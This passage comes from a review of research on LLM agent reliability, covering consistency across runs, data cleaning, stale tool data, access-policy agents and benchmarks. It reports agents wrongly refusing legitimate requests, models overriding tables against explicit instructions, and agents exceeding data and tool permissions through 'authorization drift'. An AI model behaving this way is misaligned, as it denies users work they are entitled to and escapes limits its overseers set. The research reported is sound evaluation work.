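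The trial results had already pointed to a loss. Errors made up more than half of the trial's pairs but only 108 of the 2,194 in the full set. One control in 50 broke, or 2%. At that rate, about 42 of the 2,086 pairs that the model originally got right would break, more than the 28 it fixed. The actual loss was larger, at about 68 additional errors.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, proposes repeated runs as a standard part of testing financial agents. It leaves the number of runs to each test plan but calls for more where results vary or mistakes have worse consequences. Testers would set minimum acceptable results beforehand, and an agent that missed a safety minimum would fail regardless of its average result. Each result would apply only to one combination of model version,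 tools, access rights and operating environment, and a significant change to any of these could void it.

### Agents that call tools

An agent that acts on its decisions also has to take the same actions each time it is given the same case. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

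Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls in each pair of runs by counting the calls that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. If one run searches email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, the sequences differ by one call out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. Yagubyan scored arguments, the values that the agent passes to a tool, by dividing the number of values two calls share by the number of distinct values across both. On average, tool sequences scored 0.87 and arguments 0.69.

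| Model | Tool sequence | Arguments | Identical final messages | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 7.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 4.1% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 4.7% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 7.5% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.4% | 3.3 |

The argument score is a little strict because it usually falls to zero when two runs call different tools at the same step. This counts part of the variation in tools again as variation in arguments.

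A single argument can reverse the effect of a decision. Suppose the data analyst from the earlier example asks for access to Transactions_2024, and the agent calls a tool that takes five arguments: the table, the user, the purpose, the expiry date and whether to tokenise personal data. In one run it sets tokenisation to "yes" and in another to "no". The tool sequences are identical, but the second run exposes names and account numbers. The two runs contain six distinct argument values and share four of them, so the argument score is 0.67. The score would also be 0.67 if the runs differed only in the wording of the purpose, such as "churn model" and "customer churn model". An agent merging two duplicate customer records might also call the right tool but swap the record to keep with the record to delete, and so lose the current address.

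These examples are invented. Yagubyan did not find that varying arguments caused failures. Overall, 77.1% of runs were correct, and the correlation between argument consistency and correctness was only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Tool consistency was more strongly correlated with correctness, at 0.32, but accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in it. When tool sequences had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar.

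The arguments an agent passes to its tools may matter more in work that involves money. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check customer-service agents for rule violations in the airline tasks of τ-bench. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which an agent can make even when it calls the right tool.

Vague requests also made agents less consistent. Argument consistency was 0.52 for tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. This gap was larger than the typical difference between models. Yagubyan therefore advises developers to clarify a task before they switch models. For a policy agent, that could mean rewriting a rule that two careful readers would interpret differently.

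Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two tool calls, because 60% of the differences between runs first appeared there. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so the first two calls made up most of a typical run. The finding may not apply to agents that take dozens of steps.

### Why short labels agree more than long sequences

Shrestha and Yagubyan each tested GPT-4o-mini. Two runs agreed on about 99.5% of labels for product pairs. When the model worked as an agent, similarity between runs was 0.90 for tool sequences and 0.66 for arguments, and only 4.1% of final messages matched. The tasks and temperatures differed, so the size of the drop from labelling to agent work is only a rough guide. But the three agent scores come from the same runs, and they fall as the number of possible outputs grows.

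Two runs can agree on a yes-or-no label by chance, as two coin tosses do half the time, whereas two paragraphs written independently almost never match. Runs that agree on the label can also differ in their reasoning. A model might compare the codes in one run and the descriptions in another, and still answer "same product" both times.

A sequence matches only if every choice in it matches. If each choice agreed in 99.5% of cases, independently of the others, ten choices would all agree 95% of the time and a hundred only 61%. An agent's choices are not independent, because one different search can change every later step.

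High agreement on labels does not show that the whole agent is consistent, and not every difference in its sequence of steps is worth counting. For a policy agent, the most useful comparison covers the final decision and the arguments that change its effect, such as the amount, the recipient and any conditions on access.

### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash. One benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, from which they kept only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it.

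Their 12 measures cover consistency, robustness, confidence and safety. They score whether an agent succeeds each time, takes similar actions, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare but serious violation.

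Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Confidence estimates came closer to actual success rates, but success still varied from run to run in all the models, including the newest. Agents usually chose a similar mix of actions each time but varied more in the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The smaller models' consistency fits the pattern Khatchadourian and Franco reported, although here too the models differed in more than size.

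Conditions were not exactly the same in every repeated run. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer and may phrase its replies differently each time. In GAIA, the agents search the live web, where pages and search results change. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from the agents' environment, as it would in real use.

Five runs also give a coarse score. On the (2*p* − 1)² scale for consistency, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero. Rabanser and colleagues have corrected a mistake in how an earlier version of their paper calculated this measure, so scores that other authors quote from that version may be wrong.

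Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability arises because the consistency score counts repeated failure as consistent. An agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect score of 1. If a newer model solves the same task in four of five runs, accuracy rises from zero to 80%, but consistency falls to 0.36. Progress on hard tasks can therefore temporarily lower the score. A company whose staff check every answer would still prefer the newer model, but one that lets the agent issue refunds unattended might prefer the older model because its failures are predictable.

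## Experiments that change the data

Some experiments keep the task the same but change the records. An agent can fail these tests for different reasons. It may rely on what it knows about famous films or hospitals, which doesn't help with unfamiliar ones. It may ignore evidence it needs, such as the year of a figure. Or it may write code that works on one file but goes wrong when the same records arrive late or twice.

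### Replacing known names with invented ones

Yang and colleagues tested eight language models on three public tables, which list US hospitals, films and craft beers. Each table has a dirty version and a clean one that serves as the answer key. The researchers built three variants of each table. The first contains new real records with the same kinds of errors. The second keeps the original rows and errors but gives every person, place and title a fictitious name made of English words. The third is like the second, but its names are made of meaningless syllables. The models received 20 rows at a time, each about a different hospital or film, and had to correct the errors without changing correct cells.

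In the hospital table, nearly every error replaces a letter or digit with an x, so "birmingham" might become "birminghxm". The results table gives the F1 score for repairs to names, addresses and other identifying columns. A repair counts as correct only if it matches the answer key.

| Model | Original rows | Fresh real rows | Word names | Syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
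| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Someone who knows American cities can repair "birminghxm", but a missing letter in an invented name may be impossible to guess, so part of the fall reflects lost information. Of the 219 errors in these columns, 97 were in numbers such as ZIP codes and phone numbers. A cleaner that restored none of those 97 could score at most 0.72. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.88 on the original rows, so it must have filled in some of the numbers, probably from prior knowledge of the places.

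Some of the information survived the renaming, but most models made little use of it. The syllable names are built from only 24 syllables, which recur throughout the rows the model sees. For 95 of the damaged cells, this pattern leaves only one possible repair. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, and no other model restored more than 12. The four commercial models ran with reasoning off or set to low, so they might find more of these patterns at a higher reasoning setting.

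The models were better at finding errors than at repairing them. On syllable names, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 of 0.73 for finding the damaged cells and 0.16 for repairing them. An agent that flags suspicious cells for a person would therefore lose much less performance on unfamiliar records than one that overwrites those cells.

The film table makes it easier to distinguish lost information from unused evidence. In 190 rows, the year column contains three consecutive years, such as "2014 2015 2016", and the model has to choose one. The middle year is right in 88% of these rows. The candidate years were the same in every version, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose correctly in 91% of the rows when the films had their real names, 18% with word names, and 13% with syllable names. When the films were renamed, it usually chose the first year.

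The gap is too large to come from run-to-run variation. The model evidently knew when the real films came out, so it never had to work out what the three years meant. The prompt didn't explain them, and an organisation could fix this particular failure by adding one sentence that did. But an organisation that had seen 91% on the public benchmark would be unlikely to think of adding it.

Larger models can make this problem harder to see. Among three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, F1 on the original hospital names rose from 0.22 at 7 billion parameters to 0.55 at 32 billion, but on syllable names it stayed between 0.02 and 0.04. A team that compared the three only on the public table would overestimate how much better the largest is at cleaning data with unfamiliar names.

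Two changes reduced the dependence on familiar names. When Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20 corrected rows as examples and marked the position of every error, its F1 on syllable names in the hospital table rose from 0.16 to 0.75. Access to the whole table helped more. TabClean, a system in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a cleaning program instead of editing cells, scored between 0.96 and 1.00 regardless of which names the table used. The full table has several rows for each hospital, so a correct spelling in one row can be used to fix an error in another. Neither change fixed the identifying columns of the film table, where the missing values were not in the table.

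Renaming made little difference to how well models fixed pure formatting errors. In the beer table, some cells run a city and state together, as in "San Francisco CA", and the model only has to split them. Seven of the eight models did about as well with invented names as with real ones. Models can still apply formatting rules unevenly. Rating counts in the film table have commas that the answer key omits. With syllable names, DeepSeek-V4-Pro removed the commas from 90 of 768 counts, and all 90 were in seven of the 50 batches of rows.

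### Memorised benchmarks as a source of good scores

A model that saw the benchmark's clean table in training could score well by copying it from memory. A team that chose the model for that score would have no warning that it might do worse on the team's own records, which were never in the training data.

Yang and colleagues tested for memorisation by showing models a table's header and ten consecutive rows and asking for the next row. A correct guess doesn't prove memorisation, since many values are easy to predict. In the hospital table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly predicted 47% of the values that did not appear in the ten rows. The researchers then removed every value that a simple statistical rule could predict from the full table, such as a common entry or the next number in a sequence. The model got three of the remaining 144 right. Its best result on any table after this filtering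 was 32 of 375, or 8.5%. Many of its wrong answers for the beer table were other real beers from the same brewery.

This is evidence of knowledge about breweries, with no sign of memorised rows. However, the test covered only one of the four commercial models, and tests of this type can miss memorisation. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that earlier memorisation tests failed to detect contamination (exposure to test data during training) in smaller and open models. Yang and colleagues' test included four open models, whose low scores are therefore weak evidence that they had never seen the tables.

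In a separate check, all four commercial models scored higher on fresh hospitals and films than on the original ones, the opposite of what memorised rows would produce. This comparison is also imperfect, because the fresh film table had a different mix of errors and 33 of the 34 hospitals in the fresh hospital table came from the benchmark, with updated figures. The tests suggest that the high scores came mostly from knowledge of the films and hospitals. Like memorised rows, this knowledge makes the scores overstate how well the models will do on an organisation's private customer records.

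### A cell that should stay as it is

Knowledge can also lead a model to damage a table. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave real films the wrong director in both the dirty table and the answer key. One row read:

| Name | Year | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | 2008 | Stanley Kubrick |

Pierre Morel directed *Taken*, but in the experiment the correct value is "Stanley Kubrick", so a model that changes it to "Pierre Morel" makes an error. The standard prompt asked the model to fix errors and preserve correct cells. A second prompt told it to prioritize the table over its knowledge of the world. The researchers counted only films whose real director the model could name when asked.

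| Model | Directors changed to the real one, standard prompt | Told to trust the table |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 (68%) | 12 of 57 (21%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 (98%) | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 (100%) | 10 of 57 (18%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 (93%) | 0 of 57 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 (70%) | 32 of 53 (60%) |

The same row also appeared with the title "Drikel Jouiou" in place of "Taken". No model then inserted Morel, so the familiar title must have triggered the change.

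The results for the standard prompt are hard to call failures, because the prompt did not say which source to believe and most owners of a film database would want Kubrick replaced. The second column is more worrying, because three of the four commercial models overrode the table in 18% to 40% of cases despite an explicit instruction to keep to it. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the instruction every time, which shows that a model can keep to the table when told to.

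A similar conflict could arise in business data when a table contains facts newer than the model's training data. Suppose a supplier moved its head office last month and a clerk entered the new address. An agent that remembers the old address might change it back. In this experiment, models rarely rewrote cities. Under the standard prompt, they changed at most 4% of hospital cities and 14% of brewery cities to the real ones. Entries about well-known facts are probably the most at risk. A company can test for the problem by including correct but surprising values in its trial data and counting how many the agent changes.

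### Matching sanctions records

Deciding whether two records describe the same person depends more on comparing fields than on recalling facts. Banks must check customers against official sanctions lists, which spell names differently and often leave fields empty. OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges such lists, employs analysts to decide which records match. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. They compared language models with a matcher that OpenSanctions has used in production. The matcher is a logistic regression, a formula that weighs 18 features such as name similarity and shared identity numbers, although the paper calls it rule-based.

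The table converts their error shares into errors per 10,000 pairs.

| Method | F1 | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions matcher | 0.913 | 1,410 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.990 | 90 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.985 | 130 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.955 | 60 | 610 |

The matcher produces many false matches because OpenSanctions deliberately set a low threshold. OpenSanctions would rather have analysts dismiss a false match than overlook a sanctioned person. In one false match, the matcher gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who had identical names but different identity numbers and fathers' names. The models more often made the opposite mistake, missing matches between names in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, and treating small typing errors in dates as proof that two people were different.

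F1 gives missed matches and false alarms equal weight, which doesn't suit this task. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher F1 than the matcher but missed 15 times as many true matches. A bank that feared missing a sanctioned customer might reasonably keep the matcher and use a model to help analysts sort through the false alarms.

The scores also depend on an unusual mix of cases, because a third of the pairs are matches that the database created automatically. For example, when analysts merge two records of a politician, the database also merges the linked records of the office held. If both methods got all of these automatic matches right, F1 on the pairs that analysts judged would be about 0.86 for the matcher and 0.98 for GPT-4o. The automatic matches would then inflate the matcher's score more than GPT-4o's, although Smith and colleagues describe the inflation as uniform across methods.

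In the whole dataset, 77% of pairs are true matches, whereas few customers of an ordinary bank are under sanctions. If one candidate pair in a hundred were a true match and GPT-4o kept the same error rates, only about 20% of the matches it declared would be right, compared with 99% in the test.

These pairs are harder than the random product pairs in Shrestha's study, because OpenSanctions' software first discards pairs of records with nothing in common. They also contain real errors and differences between sources. But Smith and colleagues report results only for the whole mixture, so the scores don't show how well a model would do on a new source. Most of the lists are public, so the models' training data may include them. The dataset includes the date each entry joined the database, so a later study could test models only on entries newer than their training data.

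### Evidence that agents see and ignore

An agent usually gets its data from tools, and a tool can return bad data without an error message. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's tool results on a task, then repeats the task with one result altered. Everything else comes from the recording until the agent's actions differ from the recorded ones, so a change in behaviour is easier to trace to the altered result.

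The experiment tested four models in five configurations on 120 scenarios. Forty involved tool failures such as timeouts, 40 involved bad data, and 40 involved attacks such as hidden instructions. In the bad-data scenarios, the tool returned an old value, conflicting values, an answer to a different question, or nothing at all. To pass, the agent had to point out the problem instead of relying on the result. The first four columns show passes out of 10, and the last two out of 40.

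| Agent | Stale | Contradictory | Irrelevant | Empty | All bad data | Tool failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 19 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning between calls | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 19 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 26 |

Every agent did worst in the bad-data category. In one scenario, a user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The altered tool result gives 1.21 billion, with a field showing that the number comes from the 2011 census. Llama and both Gemini configurations ignored the year and presented the figure as current. DeepSeek-V4-Pro pointed out that the census was old and added a United Nations estimate of about 1.43 billion for 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini gave a similar figure.

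A rough idea of India's population could help the model detect a bad figure here, whereas for *Taken* it had to trust the table over its own knowledge. An instruction to always trust the data would help with *Taken* but hurt here, so the instruction has to specify which source takes priority for each field.

Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. With automatic retries, it passed all 10 timeout scenarios instead of 3, because the second call returned the real data. Retries didn't help with stale data, because the second call returned the same old record. Llama passed 4 of those scenarios without retries and 3 with them. Combining all the fixes raised its score on empty results from 1 to 7 but did little for stale, contradictory or irrelevant results.

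Each fault had only ten scenarios, so a difference of one or two passes means little. Llama passed one irrelevant-result scenario in the main comparison and three when Mazumder and Lia retested it without any fix, although both runs used temperature zero. The gap in passes between bad data and tool failures is much larger. The models are older or smaller than the best now available, so the scores are weak evidence of how current frontier models would do.

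### Evidence that the agent never receives

Sometimes an agent cannot tell that a value is out of date. Besanson (2026), in *SARC-DQ*, studied an agent that orders stock for a business. The best order depends on the purchase price. Suppose a shop sells an item for $10, cannot return unsold units, and considers any demand from 0 to 100 equally likely. It should order 60 units at a purchase price of $4, but only 20 at $8. If the agent sees an old price of $4 when the supplier now charges $8, it orders 60 units, with an expected loss of $60 instead of an expected profit of $20.

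In the pilot, Claude Sonnet 5 received the ordering policy and made 100 pairs of decisions. In each pair, it saw the true price for one decision and a stale price for the other. The stale price led to a materially worse order in 42% of cases. A formula that always used the displayed price would have produced one in 43%. The agent's orders followed the displayed price almost perfectly, including in the other cases, where the price difference did no material harm.

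The agent never explicitly questioned the data in its transcripts. Besanson also checked whether it expressed doubt more often when the price was stale, but these expressions distinguished stale prices from correct ones no better than chance. Reading the agent's reasoning would therefore not have helped a reviewer decide which orders to check.

The agent couldn't have known the record's age, because that was stored in metadata (information about a record kept apart from its contents) and the agent received only the contents. A person shown only "$4" couldn't have known it either. In a later experiment with several types of hidden fault, Besanson compared four Claude models whose prices differ by a factor of about 15. The share of materially worse orders was 60% for the cheapest model and 62% for the most expensive.

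An agent given a vaguer prompt performed no worse with stale prices, but only because it barely considered price. Its orders cost far more than necessary even when the prices were correct. A team that tested only for sensitivity to bad data would have rated this agent the more robust of the two.

A coded check can catch stale records if it reads the metadata. Besanson's check compared each record's age with a limit and caught all 100 stale prices in one test. A second language model that reviewed only the contents caught none. The check had no rule for a change of unit, such as a price per box replacing a price per item, and missed every such change. Those errors accounted for most of the money lost, so the full set of checks recovered none of the total loss.

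### Programs that are right once

Some agents write a program that processes every new batch of records without the agent's involvement. A program that gives the right answer on one batch can still fail on a later one, because real systems deliver some records late, out of order or more than once.

In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) asked eleven models to write programs that keep a table up to date as batches arrive. Each model had up to three attempts to get the right answer on one fixed set of data. Kothari then ran the finished programs on the same records under different delivery schedules. Some schedules delayed records or delivered them twice, and others simulated a crash and restart. The correct final table is computed from all the records at once, so it doesn't depend on the schedule.

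On the fixed data, between 86% and 100% of each model's programs were correct. Among the correct programs, the share that later produced a wrong table without an error message ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.2% for Codestral, a coding model from Mistral. The share was 16.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Kothari repeated the experiment for all eleven models, and no rate changed by more than 5.9 percentage points.

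One of the programs by Claude Sonnet 5 adds up sales revenue. Before it stores a sale, it checks whether a sale with the same identifier is already in the history:

1. Three sales arrive in one batch, and the program correctly reports revenue of 425.
2. If one of them arrives again in a later batch, the program finds it in the history and skips it. Revenue stays at 425.
3. If a sale of 250 appears twice in the same batch, neither copy is in the history yet. The program stores both and reports 675, which is 59% too high.

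Kothari had asked for this check in the prompt but had not mentioned duplicates within a batch. The model followed the prompt, so the mistake was in the specification.

In the main test, the prompt did not mention late or repeated records. When Kothari added a paragraph warning about them, silent failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to zero on the 40 tasks. Both models could handle such records but didn't always do so unprompted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the warning reduced silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised crashes from 9.0% to 37.0%, so overall failures fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. That is still an improvement for most businesses, because people notice a crash at once, while a wrong revenue figure may go into a quarterly report.

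People make these mistakes too. Four data engineers wrote programs for five of the tasks, using the prompt without the warning. Of their programs that were correct on the fixed data, 57% later failed silently. The models' rates on the same tasks ranged from 0% to 68%. The engineers had more trouble with late and out-of-order records, while the models had more trouble with duplicates. These results cover only 19 programs, so they hint that the tasks are realistic but are not a fair comparison of people and models.

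### How well these tests represent live data

*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of publications on preparing data with language models and found that evaluation had not kept up with the methods. It also notes that researchers have fully studied and implemented relatively few agent systems in practice. Most of the evidence therefore comes from public tables and planted faults, which differ from live data.

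The answer keys for public tables can be wrong. Yang and colleagues examined Rayyan, a table of medical articles that researchers use to test data cleaners. Its supposedly clean version, which serves as the answer key, turns the date 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. The team looked up 44 of the affected articles in PubMed, a database of medical literature. The "dirty" date had the right publication year for 42 of them, and the "clean" date had the wrong year for 43. Of the 461 repairs for which TabClean earned credit, 434 reproduced this date conversion, so a cleaner can score high on this table mostly by making dates wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced "Mar-22" with 0003-3022, the journal's correct serial number, but got no credit because the answer key had "22-Mar".

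Invented names keep models from relying on what they know about famous ones, but they make the data less realistic, since real suppliers and customers seldom have names as strange as "Drikel Jouiou". A company's database also often holds earlier records of the same customer. An agent with access to those records could do much better than the models that saw 20 unrelated rows, though an agent without them might do as badly.

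Planting faults shows what caused a failure but not how often such failures happen in practice. Kothari designed the delivery schedules to expose mistakes, so a program that fails under one of them may run for months before the same conditions occur. Besanson used one ordering task and models from one company. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and ask readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. They also planted only one fault at a time, whereas a failed update can leave thousands of records stale at once.

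Tests that contain only faulty cases also cannot measure false alarms. An agent that added "this figure may be out of date" to every answer would pass all the stale-data scenarios in AgentCheck, but its users would soon stop reading the warning. A more realistic test would add faults to an organisation's recent records at roughly the rate its staff have found them in the past, then count the faults the agent misses and the good records it flags or changes.

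## Experiments that change the request or the policy

Researchers can also keep the case fixed and reword the request, which should not change the decision, or rewrite the policy, which should change only some decisions.

### One dataset, three ways of asking

Grunewald and colleagues tested their agent in a data space, a network where organisations keep their own data and share it under stated terms. Three providers offered 30 datasets, with policies that restricted use based on the requester's location, budget, purpose and type of organisation. Some datasets were irrelevant, and others had the right data but terms the requester could not meet.

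The agent ran on Magistral-Small-2509, a small open-weight model from Mistral, and handled each request in four steps:

1. It fetched the providers' catalogues and looked for datasets that matched the request.
2. It compared the policies with the requester's details and asked the user for any that were missing.
3. It chose a provider and applied for a contract. The provider's connector compared the requester's signed credentials with the policy before agreeing.
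4. A checker, which was a second agent on the same model, compared the contract with the policy and confirmed that the user had received the requested result.

The first experiment had five test cases. In three, only one provider was suitable. In the fourth, the agent had to pick the cheapest suitable offer, and in the fifth, no provider was suitable, so the agent had to refuse. The researchers combined these cases with four workloads, from fetching data to training a model on it and plotting the results, and with three styles of wording. They ran each of the 60 configurations ten times.

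The agent succeeded in 88.7% of the 600 runs. Its success rate was 98% for requests with technical wording, 96% for expert wording and 72% for casual wording. About 56 of the 68 failures were on casual requests.

One casual request read "Get me those digit pics, train a model, and show me how it did?" The technical version named the dataset and stated the budget and purpose. With the casual version, the agent had to ask for these details, and a script answered in the user's place. The 26-point gap therefore reflects missing information as well as tone. Testing casual requests that state the budget and purpose would separate the two effects.

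Most of the agent's routing errors were refusals of legitimate requests. In some cases, the scripted reply was too vague and the agent gave up. A real user could have explained further, so 72% may be too low for real conversations, though real users may also be vaguer than the script. In one run the agent chose the most expensive provider when a free one also qualified, which broke no access rule but would have made the user pay unnecessarily.

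In 23 of the 60 configurations, some runs succeeded and others failed. The other 37 had the same outcome in all ten runs, but even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72% by the Wilson formula.

### What zero leaks in 120 runs supports

The test case with no suitable provider accounted for 120 runs, and none of them released any data. If each run leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leak is (1 − *p*)¹²⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest leak rate that the result leaves plausible:

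$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 0.025$$

The true leak rate on forbidden requests could therefore be as high as about 2.5%. (The two-sided Wilson interval gives a limit of 3.1%.) Dividing 3 by the number of runs without a leak gives a good estimate of the 2.5% limit, so a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a leak to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

The leak rate for other requests may exceed even 2.5%, because the 120 runs repeated only 12 configurations of one test case. The result also describes the whole system, including the provider's connector, which could have rejected the agent's application if it had applied for a forbidden dataset. Zero leaks therefore does not mean that the model never made a wrong decision.

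### A model as the checker

The second experiment, also with 600 runs, tested only geographic rules. The requester was in Hannover, Munich, Paris, Madrid or San Francisco, and the providers required a location in the European Union, in Germany or in the German state of Lower Saxony. The requester met every other condition. To decide correctly, the agent had to know, for example, that Munich is in Germany but not in Lower Saxony.

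The checker wrongly passed three of the 330 runs in which the right decision was to refuse. It accepted Paris once and Madrid once for data restricted to Germany, and Munich once when no provider was suitable. This result is compatible with a true error rate between 0.3% and 2.6%. The connector's coded policy check blocked all 330 requests, and the system logs show that no provider signed a contract or sent data.

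The checker used the same model as the agent it was checking, so both may misread the same policy. Multiplying their error rates therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of how often both will fail. Grunewald and colleagues conclude that the checker's approval is not enough on its own and plan to add a formal policy engine.

The connector makes the same comparison every time, so repeating the tests with these locations would reveal little about it. Testing different policies would be more useful. The experiments included no rules that combine several conditions, expire after a certain date or contradict one another. The connector can't control what the requester does with the data afterwards.

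The system blocked every forbidden request, but it did not reliably serve people who were entitled to the data. Of the 270 permitted requests, 231 succeeded completely. In 13, the agent got the data but a later step failed, and in the other 26 it never got the data.

### Why over-refusal and wrongful approval need separate counts

An agent that refused every request in the first experiment would also have leaked nothing, but it would have wrongly refused in 480 of the 600 runs. A report of zero violations therefore means little unless it also gives the share of legitimate requests that the agent served.

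Overall accuracy can hide the difference too. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 requests, 900 legitimate and 100 forbidden. One agent refuses all the forbidden requests and 100 of the legitimate ones. The other approves all 1,000. Both are 90% accurate, but the first delays some users, while the second provides no access control.

The two error rates should also have different denominators. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the agent refuses, and the wrongful-approval rate is the share of forbidden requests that it approves. Dividing both by all requests would make wrongful approvals look rare whenever forbidden requests were rare.

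Separate rates for wrong refusals and wrong approvals let an organisation weigh the consequences of each. A user can usually appeal a wrong refusal, but the organisation cannot recall a dataset once it has released it. In content moderation the balance may differ, because a wrongly removed post about a fast-moving event can lose its value before anyone restores it.

### Paraphrased instructions and failing tools

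*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested whether agents still complete a task when its description changes. The 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Code scored each task by checking the system's final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat, so an agent could reach the result through different steps without losing credit.

Light changes replaced words with synonyms, reordered conditions or altered date formats. Medium changes also paraphrased the request, added irrelevant details or had the user correct a mistake partway through. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% after medium changes. GPT-4o's rate after medium changes was 88.8%. The design implies 160 runs for each model at each level of change, so Gemini's failures rose from 5 to 19. This increase is larger than chance would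 usually produce if the runs were independent, but a few fragile tasks among the 20 could account for much of it.

In a separate test, Gupta also made the tools fail on purpose, with 80 runs per fault type. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 93.75% with rate limits, which restrict how often an agent can call a service. The gap between timeouts and rate limits is only four runs, which could easily be due to chance. Some agents abandoned the task after hitting a rate limit, although they only needed to wait and try again.

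The benchmark also compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler designs are more robust, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

The advice to expect 70% to 80% success in production when a benchmark reports 90% goes further than the data support. The lowest measured score, under medium rewording combined with faults, was 84%. Each configuration had only two runs, and both models are now old.

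### Agents that exceed their permission

Agents also make access decisions that no user has asked for. An agent told to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background, even though the contact record it already has is sufficient. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorization drift. Its benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that breaks a limit on data, tools, scope or time. The table pools the results of 13 models.

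| Domain | Runs with drift | Runs that succeeded without drift |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and workspace | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| Security | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Finance and e-commerce | 40.3% | 41.7% |
| Personal and lifestyle | 39.4% | 39.1% |
| IT and cloud | 34.1% | 49.7% |
| Social and communication | 32.4% | 47.2% |
| Data and research | 32.1% | 48.4% |

An organisation that tested an agent only on data and research tasks could underestimate how often the agent would overstep in office work. But the experiment doesn't show that the domain itself causes the difference, because the tasks also differ between domains, and agents may be more likely to take some shortcuts than others.

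None of these percentages estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if two trial models took a planned shortcut in at least two of eight runs. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate, 60.5%, probably in part because of this selection. A person audited 20 tasks and found the permitted route workable in only 70% of them.

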